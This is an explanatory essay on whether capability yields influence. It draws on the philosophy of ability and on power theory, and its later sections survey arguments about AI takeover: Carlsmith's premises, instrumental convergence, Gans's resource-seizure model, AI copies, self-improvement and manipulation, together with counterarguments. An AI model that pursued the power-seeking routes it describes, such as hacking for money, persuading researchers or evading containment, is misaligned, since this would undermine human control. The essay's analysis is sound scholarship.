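# Capability and influence: whether a more capable agent has more power over outcomes

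## What capability, ability, agency and influence mean

Capability is how well an agent, such as a person, an organisation or an AI system, performs tasks when it has the access, tools and time they need. Influence is the difference the agent makes to outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. People often speak as though more capability meant more influence. How far that is true matters to the philosophy of action, political theory, the study of education and, more recently, the debate over advanced AI.

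An agent's influence depends on its circumstances as well as its capability. A concert pianist staying for a month in a mountain village with no piano is as skilled as ever, and could show it if someone brought her one, but until then she can't affect anything there by playing. A port official who is slow, misreads weather bulletins and does the job worse than half of his colleagues can still keep forty ships waiting outside the harbour, because the law lets him close it by signing a form.

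The pianist has capability but lacks opportunity, the circumstances that would let her use it. (The economist Amartya Sen used "capability" differently, to mean a real freedom to do or be something given one's circumstances, which includes opportunity.) The official has modest capability and a great deal of power. Power is the standing capacity to make a difference, whether or not its holder uses it, so he has power even on days when he doesn't sign the form. He has influence once the ships are waiting, and only to the extent that they would not have been waiting anyway. If a deputy would have signed the same form an hour later, the official added one hour to the closure.

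### What an agent can do in general, and what it can do now

Philosophers of action distinguish between *specific* and *general* ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the specific ability to serve. A player with the same training who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability. The pianist in the village has the general ability to play a sonata but lacks the specific one. Capability is close to general ability, since it assumes that the tools and access are already there, but it also includes how well the pianist plays.

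Whether general or specific ability is more basic remains an open question, and the answer affects how far anyone can rate an agent apart from its surroundings. Some philosophers start from the general ability and treat the specific one as that ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. On this view, one can grade a pianist's ability before asking whether a piano is available. John Maier reverses the order and holds that to have a general ability is to have the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. The pianist's grade then covers a range of rooms and instruments, and the grader has to specify that range, which can matter a good deal. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a general ability to serve, but it is what Simon Kittle calls a *local* one, limited to a narrow band of conditions.

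Vihvelin draws a different distinction, between narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. A duplicate of the pianist, seated at a grand piano in Vienna, would have all her narrow abilities and a wide ability that she lacks. In ordinary speech, people switch between such senses without saying so. If someone has stolen Jane's bicycle, "Jane can ride her bike" is true if it is about her legs and balance, but false if it is about how she will get to work.

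None of this quite fits the port official. In the encyclopedia's usage, an ability relates an agent to an *action*, and his action, signing his name, is something nearly every adult can do. Someone may be able to do a thing because she has the authority to do it, as *Agency and Practical Abilities* (2017) points out, but lacking authority is not the same as lacking ability. A sharper colleague may sign the same form just as well, but the effect differs because the colleague's signature closes nothing.

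*Power to and power over* (2012) explains that the political philosopher Peter Morriss uses *ability* for all the outcomes an agent could bring about if certain conditions held, and *ableness* for the narrower set it can bring about under the conditions that actually hold. An official with the authority to close a port has the ableness to close it, and his colleague would have it too if he held the office. An agent's ableness can change even if the agent does not. Two pianists who share one piano both have the ability to fill the evening with music, but at any given moment only the one at the keyboard has the ableness.

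*Power to and power over* proposes abandoning the word "ableness" because it coincides entirely with the article's own definition of power. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, calls Morriss's distinction important, though he disagrees with Morriss over whether resources are themselves power. The choice of word matters little, because there is still a gap between what an agent could do if conditions were right and what it can do as things stand. Much of the argument over capability and influence is about how wide that gap is and who can close it. *Effective agency* is ableness limited to the outcomes an agent aims at, or the power to achieve one's aims in one's actual situation.

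### Power to and power over

*Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) compares the Oxford English Dictionary's definitions of power, which include both the ability to do or effect something and control or command over others. Theorists call the first *power to*, as when a pianist at her instrument has the power to play, and the second *power over*, as when an official has power over forty captains.

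*Power to and power over* rejects the usual distinction, which treats power over as a relation between people and power to as a disposition of one agent. It argues that power to also refers to social relations, so the two phrases pick out aspects of a single concept of social power. The port example supports this. The official's power to close the harbour consists almost wholly in captains, pilots and dockers acting differently once he has signed, so without his power over them he would have no power to close it. The argument only concerns social power, though, and a hermit who can lift a heavy stone has power to do something without power over anyone. Both phrases remain useful as long as nobody expects every case to fall under just one.

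The official's power also depends on rules. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, borrow from the philosopher John Searle the idea of constitutive rules, which make possible the acts they define. Without the rules of chess, for example, nobody can move a bishop. An agent has *institutional* power through such rules and *brute* power independently of them, by force of personality, physical menace or skill in bargaining. The official's power is institutional, so if the harbour law were repealed, his signature would have no legal effect. Skill may have helped him win the post, but while he holds it his power does not vary with his skill. Institutional power also need not serve its holder's own wishes. A judge who declares a company bankrupt exercises great power, but her private wants should play no part in the decision.

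### Ability needs knowledge: the locked safe

An agent may lack the information it needs to do something, just as it may lack a piano or an office. Early AI research on planning mostly assumed that an agent knew everything relevant to its task. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, objected that real agents must usually act without complete knowledge, so they have to check both that a plan's physical prerequisites hold and that they have the information to carry it out.

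Anyone who can press the keys on a safe with a six-digit code is physically able to open it, because one of the sequences they could enter is correct. But there are 1,000,000 possible codes, so a single blind guess succeeds 1 time in 1,000,000. Someone who knows five of the digits and their places succeeds 1 time in 10. Someone who knows the whole code succeeds every time if she can reach the safe, but the code doesn't help her if she can't get into the building.

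Each digit the burglar learns multiplies the chance of entering the right code by ten, but later digits add far more to that chance than earlier ones. The first digit learned raises it from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, a negligible change, while the last raises it from 1 in 10 to certainty. None of this knowledge helps a burglar who has no chance of reaching the keypad. Opportunity can also substitute for knowledge. A burglar who knows none of the digits but can enter one code every five seconds, with no alarm or lock-out, can try all million codes in about 58 days.

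Logicians who study games have described the role of knowledge precisely. In an example from *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), player A makes a hidden move, and player B then has a winning reply that depends on A's move. B knows *that* a winning reply exists (*de dicto* knowledge of the strategy) but not *which* reply it is (*de re* knowledge), so she cannot reliably play it. The person in front of the safe who knows that some code opens it is in the same position. Under the definition in *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), a group of players has the power to bring something about only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one, and knows what the strategy is. In that article's example, British commanders trying to save a convoy meet the first two conditions after reading an intelligence report but not the third, so they do not have the power to save it.

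An outside observer with full information may therefore credit an agent with far more strategies than it can use. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes an agent's objective strategies, which are those open to it as judged from outside, from its subjective strategies, which are those it can use given its actual know-how and limited capacities. Every passer-by has an objective strategy for opening the safe, but hardly any have the know-how for a subjective one.

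Knowledge is not enough either. A retired ski instructor with bad knees may still know how to ski, and may teach it well, but be physically unable to get down the slope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether he keeps the ability in some sense, but he can't reach the bottom on skis either way.

Suppose a passer-by presses six digits at random and the door opens. Alfred Mele would say he was able to open it in a *simple* sense, the sense in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, but not in the *intentional* sense, which requires some control. Anthony Kenny rejected even the simple sense, writing that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life and still not have the ability to hit it. Kenny also noted that he could pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but could not reliably pick out a red one or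 a black one. Similarly, the passer-by can enter some code whenever he likes, but he can't enter the correct one at will.

An agent can succeed once without having an ability, or fail once despite having it, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. Jaster's proposal accounts for both cases by saying that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. The proportion required depends on the task. *Agency and Practical Abilities* observes that a basketball player who makes 40% of three-point shots is outstanding, while one who makes 60% of free throws is abysmal. So we can't say whether the person with five digits, who succeeds 1 time in 10, has "the ability to open the safe" until we set a standard. Stating the probability and the conditions is often more informative.

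### Getting what one wants without making a difference

Success can be a misleading sign of power, just as it can of ability. "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?", an essay by the political theorist Brian Barry, defines three terms that help here, and Lukes and Haglund quote its definitions. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try. Their sum is the chance of success for someone who tries. *Power* is separate from these and grows with how much opposition the agent can overcome, meaning the range of unfavourable preferences among other people within which the agent is still decisive.

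Suppose a committee of three passes a motion with two votes in favour, and one member wants the motion passed. If both of her colleagues favour it, it passes whatever she does, so her luck is 1 and her decisiveness is 0. If both oppose it, it fails whatever she does, and both numbers are 0. Her vote decides the outcome only when her colleagues split. If each of them votes by tossing a coin, the motion passes a quarter of the time without her vote and three quarters of the time with it, so her luck is 1/4 and her decisiveness is 1/2. She has the same vote in every case, but her decisiveness depends on how her colleagues vote. If a single signatory makes the decision instead, like the official at the port, he is decisive in every case, even when both colleagues oppose him. On Barry's account, that makes him more powerful than the committee member, however poor his judgement.

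A member of a voting body whose colleagues always happen to agree with her will win every vote, but this is no evidence that she has changed any outcome. Similarly, if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. He argues that some people are *systematically* lucky because their place in the social structure brings them what they want without effort. His main example is capitalists under competitive party politics, since governments that need to win elections tend to look after business anyway. As a test for telling this luck from power, he proposes that only the powerful can respond when someone challenges their interests.

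Lukes and Haglund think the test misses too much power. Governments' electoral prospects depend on capitalists' normal business, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying it on, without having to "respond" to anything. When outcomes match interests for generations, they say, "luck" is no longer a good description. They cite Scandinavia, where social democratic governments produced a different distribution of income and welfare under the same capitalist constraints, as evidence that political choices set how much power capitalists have. They also drop the requirement that power be intentional, or even active. Investors who put strangers out of work exercise power over people they have never heard of, and the United States showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

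Lukes and Haglund seem right that influence, in the sense of making a difference, does not require intention. The strangers are out of work whether or not the investor meant it. If he did not, he lacked effective agency, since the outcome was not part of his aim. But Barry's and Dowding's caution still holds, and Lukes and Haglund accept the core of it. Benefiting from an outcome does not show that someone had power, and anyone who claims that they did must produce evidence. The way to check is to ask what would have happened without the agent. If a town's developers and most of its residents want growth, and the town would have grown just as fast without the developers' efforts, the developers succeeded but had no influence. If the residents want growth because the developers own the local newspaper, the developers did have influence, but counting who got their way in the council chamber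 would never reveal it.

### Two senses of agency

"Agency" has two meanings. It can mean being the kind of thing that acts. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but it has no abilities, because only agents have abilities. According to Helen Steward, the difference is that an agent has powers it can exercise or not at a given moment, even with everything up to that moment held fixed. "Agency" can also mean being effective in acting, as when people say that a driving licence gave someone more agency. A prisoner in a cell is fully an agent in the first sense but has very little agency in the second. A landslide that blocks a valley road has a large effect but is not an agent at all.

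How capability relates to agency depends on the sense of "agency". If agency means being an actor, the question is whether a system that performs tasks better is thereby more of an agent, and the answer depends on capacities such as planning and goal-directedness. If it means effectiveness, the question is whether an agent that could do more under good conditions also achieves more of its aims under its actual conditions. Someone can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other.

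There are three competing views about where influence comes from. The first is that it comes mainly from capability, because capable agents find, win or build the opportunities and positions they lack. The second is that it comes from authority, tools and institutions, and that skill gives little influence to an agent that has none of these. The third is that capability matters only in combination with other factors, so the same gain in skill can bring a lot of influence or none, depending on what the agent already has.

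## The view that capability is the main source of influence

People who hold this view can accept that the pianist in the village can't play without a piano. But they expect that a capable enough agent would soon get out of her position by earning the money for a piano or persuading someone to send one. Most writers who have developed the idea in detail focus on advanced AI, where the gap in ability might be widest.

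Proponents of this view usually speak of "intelligence". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and says that he does not mean "achieving objectives". If intelligence meant success in achieving objectives, more of it would bring more effective agency by definition.

### The argument from human dominance

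Many animals with stronger muscles and sharper teeth than humans now depend on humans for their survival. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits the brain for human achievements such as making steel and altering DNA. It imagines how early humans would have looked to an observer on the savanna. They had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. The observer would have ruled out steel, since no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal, and would have thought the idea of humans altering DNA absurd. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2016) makes a similar argument about machines. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, so if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, our fate might depend on the machines.

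Carlsmith argues that our cognitive abilities give us power "collectively", when used "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create". His argument therefore already allows for the obvious objection that human power comes from culture and cooperation. No single person could dig the Bingham Canyon copper mine, one of his examples of human control over the environment, and nobody could design its machinery without centuries of inherited engineering. Carlsmith also concedes in a footnote that a lone human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

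The argument is harder to refute with that wording, but it supports less. Chimpanzees have not built up anything like human technology, so the human mind was probably necessary for it. But people in the tenth century had much the same brains as people today and could not have reached the moon, because they lacked the knowledge, tools and institutions that have built up since. So the argument is good reason to think that a difference in minds can lead to an enormous difference in power over many generations, but much less reason to think that one clever agent will soon have more power than its neighbours.

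Carlsmith himself calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process of building AI systems.

The objection that human influence comes from inherited culture is weaker when applied to an AI than to a lone human, because an AI could start with much of what people have written down. As Carlsmith notes, it could also form groups and invent technology. But reading doesn't provide everything that humans inherit. A system that has read all of the harbour law knows how an official closes the port but doesn't have the authority to close it.

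### The argument from conversion

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to list money and guns as things that intelligence lacks, because humans invented both. When people ask where an AI would get money, he answers that the first humans didn't find any in the forest either. But money works, as he says himself, because people keep believing in it, so a new agent can't invent its own dollars and spend them. It has to get them from people who already have some.

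The more specific claim is that enough skill can make up for starting with very little. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares a sufficiently powerful AI to a Go player who wins after giving the world's best human a two-stone advantage. It suggests that such an AI might "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000", or defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. In each case, though, somebody has supplied the AI with starting resources, either the thousand dollars and a brokerage account or the synthesizer and the three days.

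On this view, an AI that starts small could use each gain to achieve the next. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists skills that could matter most to an AI trying to take control, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and the ability to improve its own intelligence. A commenter on the guide suggests that the AI could get money through hacking or productive work, then use that money and ordinary social skills to get human researchers to help improve it.

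In this argument, an agent has goals and plans how to reach them. Money, allies and computing power would help with nearly any goal, so the agent tries to get them. It starts with little but succeeds, and nobody manages to stop it. An agent could meet some of these conditions but not others.

**Goals and plans.** Carlsmith writes planning into his description of the systems that worry him. They make and carry out plans, they understand what they would gain by having power over people, and they outperform the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. His argument then has six premises:

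1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
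6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Great capability is part of the first premise, but he treats success in taking power as a separate premise, the fifth, which could be false even if the first four were true.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, find a similar structure in the wider literature and call it the "Ur-argument". In this argument, people can build AIs that are smarter than humans and have goals, and will want to despite the risks. Those AIs will be extremely effective at pursuing their goals and will face natural pressures to seek power at humanity's expense. By default they will have neither safeguards nor goals aligned with human well-being, and stopping them will be extraordinarily difficult. Here too, the AIs' effectiveness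 and the difficulty of stopping them are separate premises.

**The usefulness of resources.** *Instrumental convergence* is Bostrom's (2012) name for the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The usual candidates are survival, keeping their present goals, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI that only wants to prove theorems but could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

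In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the thesis combines the claim that resources would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. He finds the first plausible for some of the items, but the second doesn't follow from it, because pursuing resources takes time and effort and may fail. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, it would be irrational for an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and amass resources on the way.

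Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking which choices those desires would favour. He proves that in a one-off choice between three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. But he also finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards options that allow more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping her present desires.

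A simple game illustrates the preference for later choices. Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. Gallow shows that this preference, which resembles a desire for power, can also lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing leaves more choices ahead of her than the safe option does. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

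Bales and colleagues identify the weakness in this result. Human intentions and training methods will narrow an AI's desires, so they won't be a random draw from all possible desires. People are likely to want AI systems that carry out long projects in the real world, and money and computing power help with many of these. Their survey also mentions David Thorstad, who questions whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is large enough to take seriously.

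Levinstein and Rushing take a middle position by distinguishing kinds of power. Any agent with a distant goal has reason to want *goal robust* power, a position from which it can still succeed when things go wrong. A traveller with taxi money has more of it than one without, because they can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down. *Resource control* power, which is command over money, materials and other people's actions, is the kind that threatens humanity. An agent might pursue goal robust power without pursuing much resource control power, depending on its goal and what it starts with. Money, for example, is useful for many purposes but doesn't help much if you want to become a Catholic monk. They also describe *goal agnostic* power, which an agent has if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced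 AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

These objections weaken the prediction that AI will seize power more than they weaken the view that capability is the main source of influence. The view about influence depends mainly on whether a capable agent *could* get the resources if it tried, because an agent that could easily become rich has some power even if it never tries.

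**Getting the resources.** Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives this question a mathematical form. He uses an economists' model of a "jungle", where nobody trades and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Humans are ranked by strength from 0 to 1. The AI, which wants only to make paperclips, starts with no resources and a strength of 0, and has to spend resources to become stronger. If *f*(*s*) is what the human at strength *s* owns and *c*(*y*) is the cost of reaching strength *y*, the AI chooses *y* to make the most of what it takes minus what it spends:

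∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

An agent will take everything if, at every level, the next person's resources are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them.

Suppose that people own 100 units of resources in equal shares, and that an AI must use 40*y*² units to become strong enough to overpower a fraction *y* of them. Overpowering everyone uses 40 units and brings in 100. Even the strongest 1% of people are worth attacking, since they own 1 unit and the extra strength takes about 0.8. If the AI needs 100*y*² units instead, it does best to overpower only half of the people, using 25 units to take 50. Overpowering everyone would use as many units as it gained, leaving none for paperclips. A more capable AI would presumably need fewer units to reach the same strength, so in this model capability can make the difference between a limited gain and total control.

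The AI can increase its strength only by using resources it has already taken. It starts with none, so it can never begin unless the first increase requires no resources, however few the later ones require. Gans notes that philosophers usually get past this problem by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades services with them. This is plausible for a system that talks to customers all day, but much less so for one that can't communicate with people.

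Gans then argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to build up power. The argument assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, so to gain power it would have to create an AI whose goal is power. That AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem that humans face with AI, and would leave the specialist switched off. Gans accepts that this restraint would disappear if a single AI could improve itself and keep its original goal. The result is best read as a condition under which capability would fail to turn into power, and nobody has shown that real systems will meet it.

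**Resistance.** The humans in Gans's jungle cannot form coalitions. Real people can, and a thousand weak owners who act together may be harder to rob than one strong one. Bostrom's argument needs a strong premise to overcome such resistance. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a summary from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists a premise called "Superpower", which says that an early superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth under its control. If physical means are part of the premise, the argument already assumes some of the power that the agent was supposed to gain through its capability.

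### The argument from headroom

Skill much greater than any human's might overcome a lack of money or position, even if human skill often fails to. Carlsmith argues that human ability is far from a hard limit. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

In 1962, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could, at many times the expense, build one equal to a baby, and with a little more money "the baby Newton and better". They could then teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual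 activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

How much extra ability helps depends on the task. Nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a burglar who already knows the code gains nothing from being cleverer. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson discuss the opposite case, tasks too hard for any mind to do well. Their main example is prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

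More precise measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. If an error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and instruments a million times as precise by about twenty. Quantum uncertainty rules out perfect precision, so there is a limit to how far ahead even an unlimited intellect could forecast. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, it would be harder for an AI to control a person precisely over the long term by manipulation.

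Readers of their post replied that acting well doesn't require predicting everything. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it in the part of the table where her flippers work. Another reader pointed out that a machine could be far from omniscient and still be far more capable than humans. He imagined one equal to ten trillion smart, conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed.

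Both replies seem right, and together they leave plenty of room for greater capability to increase influence. But steering, unlike prediction, requires continued access. The pinball player has to keep her hands on the flippers, and an AI that steers events has to keep observing them and acting. According to another comment on the post, opponents who observe and react faster could cancel the AI's efforts with much less intelligence. A limit on prediction therefore reduces an agent's influence most when it has only one chance to act, as when it must commit to a plan and then lose contact with the people carrying it out.

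### The argument from copies and speed

An AI might also gain influence without being smarter than a person. Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability", being far better than humans at tasks that help in gaining power, from "supernumerosity", being very numerous. Copying software is cheap and easy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if they cooperated they might seize a great deal of power. Software may also be fast. Carlsmith notes, following Bostrom, that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times, roughly ten million times as fast. This suggests that there is room for large differences in speed, though the ratio doesn't measure how much faster an AI would think, because a clock tick and a neuron firing do different amounts of work.

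The locked safe from the previous section shows what copies and speed can add. The burglar needed 58 days to try every code. A thousand copies of the burglar could finish in under an hour and a half if each could enter codes through a separate connection. If the safe has only one keypad, the copies have to take turns, and trying every code still takes 58 days. Thinking a thousand times faster doesn't help either when the keypad takes five seconds to respond.

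This argument is mainly about the number of copies. Each copy is only as capable as the original, but the group is more capable than any member at work that can be divided. Carlsmith gives the same reason for corporations outperforming individuals at such work. However, every running copy needs computing power that someone has to supply or the AI has to take, and the copies have to cooperate. Speed is not strictly part of capability either, because capability means what an agent can do given all the time it needs. A fast agent and a slow one that reach the same answer are equally capable, even if only the fast one finishes before the deadline.

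How much influence a system gains from being copied still depends on its capability. If a system can't write a convincing letter, running a thousand copies will only produce more unconvincing letters. Once it can do a job unaided, copying can multiply its influence without any further gain in skill.

### What the view must hold

If capability is the main source of influence, capable agents must be able to obtain whatever else influence requires, such as money, tools and position, quickly enough to matter and against people who resist. It is not enough for them to do better than others who have the same resources.

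How quickly an AI could gain power by improving itself depends partly on how much further improvement it gets from using its intelligence this way. Yudkowsky, in a paper on Good's intelligence explosion, calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If each round of improvement brought half the gain of the one before, the total would stay below twice the first gain. If each round brought more than the last, ability would keep growing without levelling off. Even then, the AI might have to wait for laboratories, factories and courts that work at their usual pace.

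Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work to defeat the people containing it. Those people would also be working against the AI, and they would start out in control of the power stations, the money and the legal authority. Levinstein and Rushing add that an AI's dependence on electricity and lack of a body could make a takeover much harder, and that it might prefer to keep humans around to trade with.

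People may also give AI systems power because they are useful, as Bales and colleagues expect that armies might do with drones. The AI would then receive power because of its capability, but the power would come from someone who already had it. An AI that wanted the harbour closed would likewise have to persuade the official, forge his signature, get the law changed or block the channel by force, all before the ships came in.

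## The view that influence comes from authority, tools and institutions

The port official can keep forty ships waiting because captains and pilots accept his signature. People who hold this view think most influence works this way. An agent has influence because others obey it, trust it or have given it tools, and more skill adds little unless those people respond to that skill. Skill may help someone win an office, but most of their influence afterwards comes from the office.

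### Rulers and physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to him that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. But people who talk about superintelligent AI don't have a greater Stalin in mind, so Patel concludes that he had "basically defined intelligence as power".

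Patel then tries a narrower definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts, which leaves out power. But the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill. He guesses that extreme power may be even less correlated with it than with height, and remarks that physicists don't run the world. Rulers have the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with them. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that it could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims that training AI systems to be very good at tasks such as coding is not strongly correlated with making them powerful.

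The argument about the definition depends on what "ability" means. If it means what someone can do as things stand, which Morriss calls ableness, then Stalin has more of it than any physicist, because he can order a hundred physicists to build him a bomb. If it means what someone could do from a given starting position, we would have to compare how far Stalin and the physicist got with the same job and budget, and Stalin's office would no longer count in his favour. Carlsmith avoids the problem by saying that he doesn't mean "achieving objectives" by intelligence. Patel's argument does work against anyone who defines intelligence as success in achieving goals, measures it with mathematics problems, and then expects the best scorer to succeed at everything.

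His remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose power and intelligence each follow a bell curve in a city of a million people, with a correlation of 0.5. The most powerful person would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean in power but, on average, only about 2.4 above it in intelligence, a level that about 7,500 people in the city would exceed. So the most powerful person would almost certainly not be the most intelligent, even though intelligence mattered a good deal.

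*AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies that powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can. They can't raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists, and an AI could hire people too. But hiring takes money or authority, which is Patel's point. A reader of Patel's essay made the better objection that a single AI could understand both people and physics, while a great physicist may be hopeless with people and a ruler may not know what physics makes possible. The AI could also run as thousands of cooperating copies.

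Patel's comparison with height concerns only abstract reasoning, but political skill is also a capability. Politicians have to read rivals' intentions and hold coalitions together, and some do this much better than others. If we count such skills, the rise of a ruler who started with nothing is evidence that capability is the main source of influence.

Part of his argument is still right, though. When an American president's term ends at noon, he is as persuasive as he was a minute earlier, but the generals no longer take his orders, because that part of his power came from the office. Social skill may have won him the office, but only because it existed and the rules let him compete for it. There is only one presidency, however many gifted politicians there are, and an AI with the best political judgement in the world still couldn't stand for election, so it would have to work through someone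 who could.

### Clever people and clever countries

Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel attributes the difference to the spillover effects of intelligence. People in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors, and much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. The comparison between countries can't establish this by itself, because richer countries also feed and school their children better, which raises test scores.

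Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build a global empire.

Trevithick had little money and little power over anyone, but he may still have had a lot of influence. If high-pressure steam would have arrived decades later without him, he made a large difference. He lacked control over how others used his engine and a share of what they earned from it. So his life is good evidence that capability doesn't reliably bring wealth or power over people, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't bring influence.

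Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink everyone. The distinction between an individual and a group is less sharp for AI than for people, because copies of one system could staff a whole firm. But a firm also needs customers, a bank account and courts to enforce its contracts, which the copies can't supply.

### Limits outside the system

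The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that what matters about AI is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between power and capability. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to change the planet's climate. On this account, human ability is whatever people can do with the technology they have, including AI.

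Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worry that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that this will lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which aims to keep powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can keep more capable systems from gaining power. Their proposed methods include auditing, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and "least privilege", a security principle that gives each program only the access its task requires.

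They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written later that year, that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The original essay compares AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Similarly, developers of a drug or an economic policy have to try it on people.

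Older essays make similar arguments. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that intelligence depends on its situation and most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism by thinking about it, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out.

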